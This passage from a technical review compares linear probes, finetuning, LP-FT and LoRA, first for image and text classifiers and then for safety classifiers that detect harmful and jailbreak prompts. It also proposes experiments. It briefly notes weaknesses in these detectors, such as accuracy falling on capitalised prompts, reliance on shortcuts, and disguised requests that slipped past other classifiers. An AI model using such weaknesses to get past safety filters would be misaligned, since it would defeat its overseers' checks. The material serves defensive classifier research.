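With a slightly flawed feature (b = 0.9), LP-FT fits the training data exactly, as finetuning does, and its test error is as low as the probe's. At b = 0.5, LP-FT does worse than both. Training the probe makes the head too large (1.2) to compensate for the weak second input. Finetuning then repairs the second input but leaves the head too large, so LP-FT can carry over the probe's mistakes.

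Boursier and Flammarion describe the same problem in a network that has to learn a missing feature. The correct output in their model is a sum of features that all have weight 1. If a probe lacks one of these features, training raises its weights on the others to compensate. With 20 known features and unlimited data, their formulas give a best weight of about 1.045 for each. Finetuning therefore starts from slightly wrong weights, and in their experiment LP-FT did not reach zero test error. With their fast-head method, the weights return to 1 as the network learns the missing feature. LP-FT may still be the better method on real images, since Kumar and colleagues found that it did better on Living-17 than finetuning with a higher head learning rate.

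### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues trained on six image datasets in 2022 and tested on ten OOD sets. They used a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 with various kinds of pretraining for the rest. They chose all settings on in-distribution validation data and used the OOD images only for testing. Each result is the average of three runs, except on ImageNet, where they ran each setting once and halved the length of each LP-FT stage to keep the compute equal.

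| Accuracy (%) | Finetuning | Probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| OOD, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (new kinds of object) | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 (new species) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet (sketches to other styles) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
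| FMoW (new continents) | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet, average of 4 OOD sets | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on both in-distribution and OOD data. On OOD data, it beat finetuning by 9.6 points, about a quarter of which came from DomainNet, but it beat the probe by only 2.7 points, more than half of which came from the two CIFAR-10 tests. LP-FT and the probe were within a point of each other on Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW. Kumar and colleagues count LP-FT as best or tied for best on all ten OOD sets, although the probe's average on Entity-30 was 0.9 points higher, which is within the margin of error. For a developer who cares only about data from new sources, finetuning after training the head therefore added little on several of these datasets, and it mainly improved accuracy on familiar data.

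Finetuning beat the probe on only two of the ten OOD sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are near-copies of the original datasets, and LP-FT beat finetuning even on CIFAR-10.1. LP-FT failed most clearly on in-distribution images from FMoW, where finetuning reached 56.5%, LP-FT 51.8% and the probe 49.1%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features were poor for these images. If so, LP-FT would preserve their flaws because it keeps the features close to their pretrained state.

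The features moved much less under LP-FT, as the theory predicts. On Living-17 the average distance was 0.0011 for in-distribution images and 0.0009 for OOD ones, 17 to 19 times less than under finetuning. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the comparison, LP-FT again beat finetuning on OOD images, by 11 points on Living-17 and 35 on DomainNet. But it was only 1.4 points better than the probe on Living-17, and 0.2 points worse on DomainNet. On CIFAR-10, where the features had to change more, finetuning was a point better on in-distribution images, and each method did better on one of the two OOD tests.

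Later work in other fields suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the backbone and the amount of data. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, a 2026 study of brain-recording models, found that finetuning did worse than a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. Finetuning lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25. The study attributes the losses to feature distortion but did not try LP-FT. In particle physics, *RINO* (2026) trained the head for five epochs before unfreezing the backbone. This gave the same peak accuracy as ordinary finetuning, with much less variation between runs.

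With few labels, LP-FT may not restrict finetuning enough. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that finetuning a whole vision transformer on limited data often lowered accuracy, even with a trained head. *RoFt-Mol* (2025) compared LP-FT with finetuning only selected layers on few-shot molecular tasks. LP-FT averaged 78.6 against 78.3 for selected layers in one set of tests, and 77.7 against 79.5 in another. There is also evidence against using the probe alone. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods across six training domains and found that linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy, 61%, and full finetuning the highest, 73%.

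### What changes in language models

Tomihari and Sato extended the explanation to Transformers. For small weight changes, they split the change in the model's output for an input x into two parts:

Δf(x) = η Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ,

where P(x, xᵢ) = (φ₀(x) · φ₀(xᵢ) + 1) I and F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ.

As before, η is the learning rate, δᵢ the initial error on training example i, V₀ the starting head, φ₀ the pretrained features and Θ the neural tangent kernel of the backbone. I is the identity matrix. P is the part from adjusting the head, and F is the part from adjusting the features. Only F depends on the size of V₀, so the features need to move less when the head is large.

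Probing produces a large head because, once the head points in a useful direction, making it larger raises the probability of most correct labels and so lowers the cross-entropy loss. Finetuning can lower the loss by changing the features instead, so its head barely grows. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, probing increased the norm of the head (the square root of its summed squared weights) from 0.95 to 121, while finetuning left it at 0.95. On CB, a small language-inference dataset, feature changes accounted for about 20% of the change in the output with an untrained head and nearly 100% with a trained one.

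Tomihari and Sato tested the effect of size directly by multiplying the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100. The features almost always moved less when the head was larger. A smaller learning rate also reduces movement, and on the Amazon reviews LP-FT used one ten times smaller than finetuning did. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both methods used the same learning rate, and the average feature change was still only 2.3 with LP-FT, compared with 22.3 with finetuning.

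The effect on accuracy was much smaller for text than for images. Tomihari and Sato used RoBERTa-base, a small text model from 2019. Of eight standard language tasks, LP-FT beat finetuning on five by 0.3 to 3.2 points and lost on two by less than a point. On the eighth, every method had the same average score, which is the score a model would get by always predicting the most common label. To test OOD accuracy, they trained on 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested on three other sentiment datasets.

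| Accuracy (%) | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Finetuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| LP-LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

The probe did worse than finetuning on all three OOD sets, by as much as 16 points, which is the opposite of the usual result on images. RoBERTa's frozen features are probably poor for this task, since the probe was also nearly 6 points behind on the Amazon reviews themselves. LP-FT averaged 57.1% on the three OOD sets and finetuning 56.4%. Scores varied by one to three points between runs, so this difference is too small to show that LP-FT generalises better.

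### LoRA and calibration

Probing before LoRA (LP-LoRA) lowered accuracy on all three OOD collections, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. On two of the standard tasks, LoRA alone had failed to train, because its accuracy (50.9% on SST-2 and 68.4% on MRPC) matched the share of the most common label and did not vary between runs. LP-LoRA reached 94.2% and 87.8% on these tasks. Training the head first may prevent that kind of failure, but better tuning might have done so too.

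Tomihari and Sato also give a theoretical reason to expect LoRA and full finetuning to behave alike. For a linear backbone and one small step, the head's part P is identical for the two methods, and the features' part F for LoRA is close to σ²r times its value for full finetuning. Here r is the rank of the added matrices and σ² is the variance of the random starting values in A. The approximation holds within error tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − 4 exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4). At rank 8, which they used in their experiments, this bound is negative for every ε between 0 and 1, so it guarantees nothing. It can be positive only at rank 38 or above. Their measurements on CB are better evidence, because the kernels for LoRA and full finetuning had similar ranks and patterns of singular values.

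A large head makes the model overconfident. On BoolQ, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 18.9 points for LP-FT and 13.6 for finetuning. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on validation data, reduced these gaps to 2.4 and 1.8. It can fail when there is little validation data. On CB, which had 25 validation examples, it increased LoRA's gap from 12.9 to 16.2.

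For a two-class harm detector, dividing every logit by the same temperature T leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged, so AUROC and the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate stay the same. Decisions at a cutoff of 0.5 also stay the same, because dividing by T cannot move a probability across 0.5. Overconfidence therefore matters mainly when an operator reads the score as a probability or fixes the cutoff at another value, such as 0.9. A value of T fitted on familiar data may not suit new data. On the unfamiliar species in Living-17, Trivedi and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.126 for LP-FT, compared with 0.088 for the probe and 0.071 for finetuning.

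### How long to train the head

Training the head to convergence isn't always best. Ren and colleagues trained it for between 0 and 200 epochs before finetuning and used validation accuracy to choose the length. Across ten combinations of pretraining and target data, the chosen length gave better test accuracy than either extreme. The gain over the better extreme was often below one point, but the worse extreme could be far less accurate. With features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on a flower dataset was 60.7% with no head training, 44.0% after 200 epochs and 63.7% at the chosen length. After 200 epochs, the head classified only 7% of its training images correctly, so the features needed to change.

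If the head fits the training data too quickly, label smoothing can leave some error that finetuning then reduces by changing the features. The developer trains the head with a target below 1 for the correct class, such as 0.9 plus a small share given to every class, and then restores the original labels for finetuning. This helped when the pretrained features were good but failed on the flowers with CIFAR-10 features, where accuracy was 42.3%. These tests were all in-distribution, so they do not show which head works best on data from a different distribution.

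The penalty on the probe's weights probably has a similar effect to the length of head training. A weak penalty lets the head's weights grow large, which keeps the features from changing much during finetuning. Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the most accurate probe, but in LP-FT it also affects how much the backbone changes. It would make sense to tune the penalty, the length of head training and the learning rate together, based on accuracy after finetuning.

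### Shortcuts remain

LP-FT cannot fix a head that has learned the wrong rule. Trivedi and colleagues showed this with images that paired a CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit. The picture determined the label, but the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, so a network could do well by using the digit alone. In the test, the digits were random and the pictures came from STL.

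| Accuracy with random digits (%) | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Probe | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| LP-FT | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |

Finetuning relied heavily on the digit as a shortcut, while LP-FT avoided most of the damage. LP-FT beat the probe when 5% of the training images contradicted the shortcut, but did slightly worse than the probe when almost none did. If a head already reaches a low loss by using the shortcut, finetuning has little error left from which to learn anything else.

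Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed how they trained the probe, trying both perturbing the features to make the examples harder and averaging several probes with sparse weights. On the digit images, the modified versions of LP-FT were at least 2 points better than the original. On real data, they raised OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 88.5–89.0%, but made no meaningful difference on Living-17 or DomainNet.

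### Other ways to limit the change

Some methods keep the finetuned weights close to the original ones without relying on a trained head. WiSE-FT finetunes the network, then averages the original weights W₀ with the finetuned weights W₁ using (1 − α)W₀ + αW₁, where α is between 0 and 1. The original network must be able to do the task before finetuning, as CLIP can when given the class names. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses WiSE-FT as a standard baseline for image models. L2-SP instead penalizes distance from the original weights during training.

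*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) argues that such methods still need a lot of computation and tuning. *FACT* (2026), a method for small labelled sets, instead adds a small classifier made of attention pooling and logistic regression to LP-FT as a third stage. A fair comparison with either approach has to give LP-FT the same amount of tuning.

### A test on safety labels

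In the closest safety experiment, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reversed the order. It finetuned a text encoder to separate harmful from harmless examples, then trained a classifier on the encoder's features. Across four benchmarks, this classifier was 3.8 to 12.6 points more accurate than the same kind of classifier trained on the original encoder's features. The paper finetuned a separate encoder for each benchmark, so the result shows that finetuning can improve features for safety data like the training data. It doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to data from a new source, or whether starting the finetuning from a trained head would have helped.

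To settle the question, researchers could compare a linear probe, full finetuning from a random head, LP-FT, LoRA and LP-LoRA on the same backbone and labelled prompts. They should try the same number of learning rates for each finetuning method, including very small ones, and choose settings using only the training sources. Leave-one-dataset-out testing would measure performance on new data, ideally as the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. The experiment should cover both a few hundred labels and many thousands, and at least two backbones, since the results above vary so much between backbones.

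The pooling and the loss would have to stay the same in both stages of LP-FT. Some safety probes are more than a plain logistic regression. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, smooths a probe's scores over neighbouring tokens and weights the highest-scoring tokens more heavily in training. If the second stage dropped the smoothing and weighting, the copied head would no longer fit the training data, and the large initial errors that LP-FT is supposed to avoid would return. Two further runs, one from a random head at LP-FT's learning rate and one from a random head as large as the probe's, would separate the benefit of starting with the probe's direction from the effects of a small learning rate and a large head.

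If finetuning underperforms because of the random head, LP-FT should match the probe on the left-out dataset and match finetuning on the familiar ones. If the probe and LP-FT both fail on the left-out dataset, the likely cause is a shortcut in the training data or a feature the backbone lacks. Fitting a new head to some of the left-out data would help distinguish the two, because it would succeed if the backbone already had the right features and fail if it did not.

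## Does the theory apply to safety classifiers built on language models?

Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts that a probe will outperform finetuning on out-of-distribution data if the pretrained features are good, the test data are very different from the training data, and finetuning starts from a poorly aligned head. Safety classifiers mostly have good features, at least for plainly worded requests, and they often face large distribution shifts. Whether the head starts poorly aligned depends on how the classifier gives its verdict. Even when all three conditions hold, a probe can outperform finetuning for reasons unrelated to feature distortion.

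### Language models already represent harm

Simple classifiers can pick out harmful requests from the activations of models that nobody has trained to refuse them. Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, fitting a single direction in each with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The models were three versions from each of four families: a base model trained only to predict text, an instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" model with weights edited to stop it refusing. The average AUROC was 0.982, and it differed by at most 0.013 between versions in the same family.

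Other studies also suggest that these features come from pretraining. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of ordinary prompts, and its AUROC was 0.015 to 0.017 higher for base models than for their instruction-tuned versions. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that weak classifiers separated malicious from normal inputs about equally well in aligned and unaligned models, with close to 100% accuracy from the early layers on. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that moral categories were linearly separable in all seven base models it tested, though the separation was sometimes weak and later training changed its strength.

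On Llorente-Saguer's test set, however, the probes caught 80% of harmful prompts on average at a 1% false positive rate, while the finetuned guards Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard caught 93% and 99.6%. The guards had seven or eight billion parameters and much more training data, so this doesn't show that finetuning caused the gap. All the prompts were single, cleanly written requests in English, so the results don't show whether the same features identify disguised requests.

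The proof that probes outperform finetuning also assumes more training examples than features. Small probing experiments violate this assumption. Llorente-Saguer, for example, used 200 examples with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 features. The probe probably worked anyway because most of the signal lies along one direction. When he removed that direction from the activations of four instruction-tuned models and fitted a new direction, the average AUROC was only 0.598.

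Developers sometimes judge that a backbone lacks the features they need. *InGuard* (2026), a safety filter for image generators, finetunes its whole backbone because earlier training had adapted the features to the type of image data but not to safety. This rationale for the design doesn't by itself show that a frozen backbone would have done worse.

### How different the test data are

In the linear theory, a large shift means that test inputs vary in directions that the training inputs don't cover. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the number of weights in a neural network corresponds to the input dimension. Alderete and colleagues finetuned 396 million weights on 29,095 prompts, so their training data could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. By this count, almost any new dataset could include directions that the training data don't cover, but the practical effect varies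 a lot.

Whether test prompts come from a new dataset is a poor measure of how far they have shifted from the training data. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes on harmful prompts from AdvBench, and they still averaged an AUROC of about 0.96 when separating harmful prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from ordinary instructions. But just putting prompts in capital letters lowered the accuracy of Alderete and colleagues' finetuned classifiers by 8 to 23 points, even on the dataset the classifiers were trained for.

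Sometimes the definition of harm changes too. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters had an F1 score of only 4.3 out of 100 on PolicyGuardBench, one of several newer and more complex guardrail tests. The theory assumes that one rule, w⋆, gives the correct labels for both training and test data. If a new dataset uses a different rule, a head that is perfect for the old labels will mislabel some of the new data, even if the features are preserved. Finetuning for such settings need not greatly reduce earlier performance. For this guard, it lowered average F1 on eight standard benchmarks by only 0.35 points.

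### Reusing the output layer

The theory applies directly to a classifier with a new head, because the head starts with random weights. A guard model that answers in words reuses the language model's pretrained output layer, so the argument about random weights applies less directly. But the lower bound on finetuning's error depends on how poorly the head is aligned with the task, and a pretrained output layer can also be poorly aligned.

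One way to check is to measure how well the model classifies prompts before finetuning. Alderete and colleagues did this by comparing the scores that models gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe". Their small decoder, a model that reads text from left to right, had a balanced accuracy of 48% (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts), no better than chance. Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a much larger model already trained to follow instructions, reached 79%. Finetuning the small model therefore starts from large errors, even with a pretrained output layer. The larger model would start from smaller errors, so finetuning should need to change its features less.

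LoRA often leaves the output layer frozen, which makes that layer's initial alignment more important, because freezing it helps only if it is already close to correct. In the two-input example from earlier, the truth is (1, 1), the pretrained feature is (1, 1), and the only training point is (1, 0). If the output weight v is frozen at 0.5, finetuning fits the training point by raising b₁ to 2, and the output on the test point (0, 1) stays at 0.5 instead of 1. If v can also move, it rises to 0.83 and the test error is smaller.

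### A controlled test of LoRA and full finetuning

In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues published a comparison of two Ettin models pretrained on the same text, a decoder and an encoder (which reads the whole prompt in both directions). Using the same training prompts throughout, they finetuned each model with a new classification head and also trained the decoder to write a verdict, either alone or followed by a one-sentence reason. They repeated most settings with 15 random seeds, but used nine for the settings that included a reason.

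The models were trained on Aegis 2.0 and tested on three OOD datasets: WildJailbreak (synthetic prompts, many of them disguised), ToxicChat (real user prompts) and OR-Bench (mainly harmless prompts that look harmful). The table gives balanced accuracy for Aegis 2.0, WildJailbreak and ToxicChat, and the share of harmless prompts flagged for OR-Bench, all in percent.

| Classifier | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench: wrongly flagged |
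|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new head, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 |
| Encoder, new head, full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 |
| Decoder, new head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 |
| Decoder, new head, full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |
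| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 |
| Ministral 8B, prompted for a verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 |

Every finetuned model beat the prompted 8B model on Aegis 2.0, by 1 to 8 points, but scored 8 to 23 points below it on WildJailbreak. The 8B model also flagged far fewer of the harmless OR-Bench prompts than the finetuned models did, while still catching 95% of the harmful prompts in a separate OR-Bench set.

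Changing the threshold would not fix this. When Alderete and colleagues set the thresholds of the models with new heads so that they caught as many harmful OR-Bench prompts as the 8B model did, the finetuned models flagged between 30% and 87% of the harmless ones. An avoidable flaw in the training data may have contributed. One file repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts, which raised the unsafe share to 59%.

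Feature distortion or a small backbone that never had the necessary features could explain these results. A probe on the frozen Ettin models would help distinguish the two, but the experiment didn't include one. The 8B model is a poor substitute because it is about 20 times larger, comes from another family and wasn't trained on Aegis 2.0.

The experiment does allow a rough test of the random-head argument. Decoders with a new head and decoders that reused the output layer did about equally badly on WildJailbreak and ToxicChat. On OR-Bench, the reused layer did better with full finetuning and worse with LoRA, but the results varied too much between seeds to show an advantage for either. The theory would predict this similarity if alignment matters more than randomness, since the reused layer also started at chance.

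The standard deviation across seeds for the fully finetuned decoder with a new head was 0.9 points on Aegis 2.0 but 15 points on OR-Bench. Models that fit the familiar data about equally well can therefore classify unfamiliar prompts very differently.

### Training fewer weights was not safer

Across four pairs of models and three OOD tests, LoRA did worse than full finetuning in ten of the twelve comparisons. One might expect the opposite if changing the backbone harms generalisation, because LoRA trains about a fiftieth as many weights. On the encoder, full finetuning's lead grew from 2 points on Aegis 2.0 to nearly 6 on WildJailbreak. LoRA did better only on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, and only when the models also learned to write a reason.

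Poor tuning may be part of the cause. On the encoder, the preset learning rates for LoRA and full finetuning were each four times the best rate found in a later search. This lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points but full finetuning's by only 0.2. Better rates removed LoRA's disadvantage on Aegis 2.0. The OOD results in the table come from the preset rates, so better tuning might have removed LoRA's disadvantage there too.

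The theory doesn't predict that LoRA preserves features better than full finetuning. In a linear backbone, full finetuning on an input x leaves the features of an orthogonal input u unchanged. The first small step of LoRA changes them in proportion to (Ax) · (Au), where A is LoRA's randomly initialised matrix. If x and u have equal length, this product is typically 1/√r the size of (Ax) · (Ax), where r is the rank. At the rank of 16 used in this study, features that full finetuning would leave unchanged therefore change by about a quarter as much as those of the training input, in a random direction.

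The training target made a bigger difference than the number of weights. Training the decoder with LoRA to give a reason after its verdict raised accuracy on WildJailbreak by 13 points and cut the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts it flagged from 66% to 29%. Training on reasons written for other prompts cut that share to between 41% and 44%, and adding the same fixed sentence after each verdict cut it to 58%. Some of the benefit may reflect a poorly tuned baseline, since halving the verdict-only model's learning rate improved its accuracy on Aegis 2.0 by 1.7 points. But the model trained to write reasons received more training signal than the verdict-only model, and it generalised better.

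The number of trainable weights is a poor predictor of how much finetuning will damage a classifier. A frozen probe is a special case because it leaves the features unchanged.

### Other reasons a probe might win

Probes often run on larger models than the finetuned classifiers they compete with. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish prompts expressing positive emotions from those expressing negative ones. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than 2,000 numbers per activation than in smaller ones, but the models also came from different families, so size was not the only difference. A large model seems unnecessary for detecting plainly harmful requests, since Llorente-Saguer reached an AUROC of 0.98 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 numbers per activation, though size may matter more for disguised requests.

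**Access to middle layers.** A probe can use whichever layer works best, while a finetuned classifier usually has its head on the last one. The best layer depends on the pooling method. In Qwen2.5, Llorente-Saguer found that directions based on max pooling, which keeps each dimension's largest value across the tokens, fell below an AUROC of 0.80 in layers 2 to 20. But in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, last-token pooling worked best at layer 12, with an AUROC of 0.99. Trying many layers for the probe but only one for the finetuned model gives the probe an extra chance to do well.

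A probe has fewer shortcuts available because it can use only those that the frozen activations already reveal, while finetuning can build new features to detect others. Alderete and colleagues' results contain a hint of this. Their models with new heads ranked harmful prompts worse than the 8B model did on all three OOD tests, but did as well or better on forum prompts labelled only by whether they were jailbreak templates. The models with new heads may have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak more than the harm in it, or they may have memorised some of the forum prompts, since these overlap with the training data.

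**Preserved features.** This is the explanation from feature distortion theory, in which finetuning damages features that the probe leaves intact.

### Probes learn shortcuts too

Research on shortcuts suggests that the problem is often how the head weights the features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, finetuned an image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. The network's accuracy on its worst group, such as waterbirds on land, was 74%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy on that group rose to 94%, so the network had learned to recognise the birds but had given too much weight to the background.

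They then froze the finetuned backbones and trained new heads on small sets in which every group was equally common. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, a classifier can use mentions of demographic groups such as Muslims or women as a shortcut. The new head raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70% but lowered average accuracy from 92% to 87%.

This is compatible with feature distortion. The rare groups in these tests combine things that the network saw in training, such as waterbirds and land, whereas distortion concerns directions that are missing from the training data. When directions are missing, a new head may not be enough, as the earlier experiment with CLIP showed.

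Retraining only the last layer isn't enough to remove a shortcut. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four datasets, including CivilComments. Retrained last layers did no better than ordinary training when the retraining data had the same balance of groups as the original training set. Most of the benefit of retraining came from better-balanced data. A small head trained on unbalanced safety data is therefore likely to learn the shortcuts in that data.

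Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, explain how this happens. Once a shortcut lets a classifier label most training examples confidently, those examples produce almost no gradient. The classifier then gets little training signal to learn the true feature and may memorise the exceptions instead. This applies to logistic regression, the usual linear probe, as well as to deep networks. In a simulation with 1,026 features and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it was trained on thousands of examples.

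In the same simulation, linear discriminant analysis, which models how the features are distributed in each class, relied very little on the shortcut after 16 examples. With unlimited data, it weights each feature in this simulation by its mean divided by its variance. If the true feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.15, and the shortcut, which is +1 or −1, has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36, the shortcut gets 5% as much weight as the true feature. If the true feature's standard deviation is 0.6, the shortcut gets 80% as much weight, and Li and colleagues found that the method did worse than logistic regression in that case. The difference between class means, which Llorente-Saguer used for some of his probes, doesn't divide by variance, so it would give the shortcut 80% as much weight as the true feature in both cases. Two linear probes on the same frozen features can therefore differ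 greatly in how much they rely on a shortcut.

Safety data contain shortcuts that a probe can easily learn. Harmful prompts in AdvBench end with a full stop and the harmless prompts in Llorente-Saguer's data usually don't, so the full stop alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99 until he removed it. For images, *SafetyPairs* (2025) reports that linear probes generalised better when their training data also included safe versions of unsafe images, edited to change only what made them unsafe. This suggests that the original probes relied partly on irrelevant details.

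### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would vary the number of trainable layers while using the same backbone, labelled prompts and pooling throughout. With zero trainable layers, the classifier is a probe. Researchers could then unfreeze one layer at a time below the head, up to full finetuning, and repeat this with the head at a middle layer and at the last one.

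| Explanation for the probe's lead | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Larger backbone | The lead disappears when both methods use the same backbone |
| Middle layers | The lead disappears when both heads read the same layer |
| Fewer shortcuts | The lead grows as a planted shortcut gets stronger, and a new head trained on balanced data restores the finetuned model |
| Preserved features | The lead remains without a shortcut and grows with the shift, and a new head restores only part of the loss |

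Researchers could use the full stop as a convenient planted shortcut, adding one to 90%, 95% or 100% of the harmful training prompts and none of the harmless ones, then reversing the pattern in the test. Starting some finetuning runs from a trained head (LP-FT) would further test the explanation that probes do better because they preserve pretrained features, although LP-FT has brought only small gains on text so far. To measure the effect of size, researchers could repeat the experiment across the Ettin family, which has matched models from 17 million to one billion parameters.

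*MMDG-Bench* (2026) ran a similar experiment outside safety, unfreezing between one and four stages of an image network. Accuracy changed by less than two points, but the benchmark did not include a fully frozen network for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues ran part of the experiment on bioweapons requests.

Each depth needs its own learning-rate search and many runs. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that finetuned models flag has a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds. If the same holds here and the probe hardly varies, n finetuning runs have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × 15/√n points. With 15 runs, that is 11 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 71 runs at each depth.

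## Which method wins when both learn from the same safety labels?

When a linear probe and a finetuned model learn from the same safety labels and start from the same backbone, the finetuned model usually wins. Probes have beaten finetuned models mostly when the probes used a larger backbone or were trained on data closer to the test data. Linear probes may lose mainly because they are too simple to use everything in the frozen activations, rather than because finetuning changes the features. In several experiments, a larger classifier trained on a frozen backbone came close to finetuning or outperformed it.

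### The same backbone, probed and finetuned

Cunningham and colleagues came closest to unfreezing a backbone layer by layer. They trained detectors of requests for bioweapons information on about 70,000 prompts generated by Claude 3.5 models. Half of the prompts were harmful, and the set included ciphers, jailbreak templates and several languages. They made about 4,000 harmful test prompts by disguising dangerous biology questions, sometimes in ways absent from the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had attacked a model protected by other classifiers and got harmful answers. The harmless test prompts included some from OR-Bench that only look harmful.

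They scored each detector by a version of AUROC that uses only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and puts those rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

Finetuning all of the largest model tested gave the best detector, well ahead of every linear probe on that model. Retraining only the model's last layer came close. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one, as any differences were within the variation between runs.

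The score didn't fall as finetuning changed more layers, which suggests that finetuning didn't damage the features needed to recognise new jailbreaks. But this was a weak test of feature distortion, because the retrained models answered a written question about biological harm and so started from an output layer that probably already suited the task.

Most of the improvement came from going from a probe to one retrained layer. The layers below it stayed frozen, so this gain came from putting a more powerful classifier on top of frozen activations. A full layer can compare tokens and combine features nonlinearly, while a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of features.

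Performance on data from the training source predicted these test results poorly. Each model saw every training example only once, so its loss on the last 100 batches measured how well it predicted new examples from that source. The partly retrained models did no better on this measure than much smaller finetuned models, but they did far better on the test set. A developer choosing by validation loss would have rejected the large model with a single retrained layer, even though it performed about as well on the test as a fully finetuned model a quarter of its size.

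Cunningham and colleagues think the larger backbone generalises better in ways that don't show up in the training data. Preserved features could also explain the pattern, but the fully finetuned large model still did best on the test, so preserving features gave no overall advantage.

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similarly fair comparison on more ordinary kinds of harm. It compares logistic regression on frozen activations with LoRA finetuning on each of four backbones. The tasks were detecting subtle hate speech (ToxiGen), unsafe prompts (Aegis 2.0), unsafe responses (BeaverTails) and hallucinated content (SummEdits). The test data came from the same datasets as the training data.

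They also trained a ladder network, a scaled-down copy of the backbone that runs beside it and takes in its activations at every layer. The backbone stays frozen. The table gives the AUROC of each classifier.

| Backbone | Classifier | ToxiGen | Aegis 2.0 | BeaverTails | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | Ladder network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
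| | LoRA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| | Ladder network | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| | LoRA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| | Ladder network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| | LoRA | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gemma2-9B | Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
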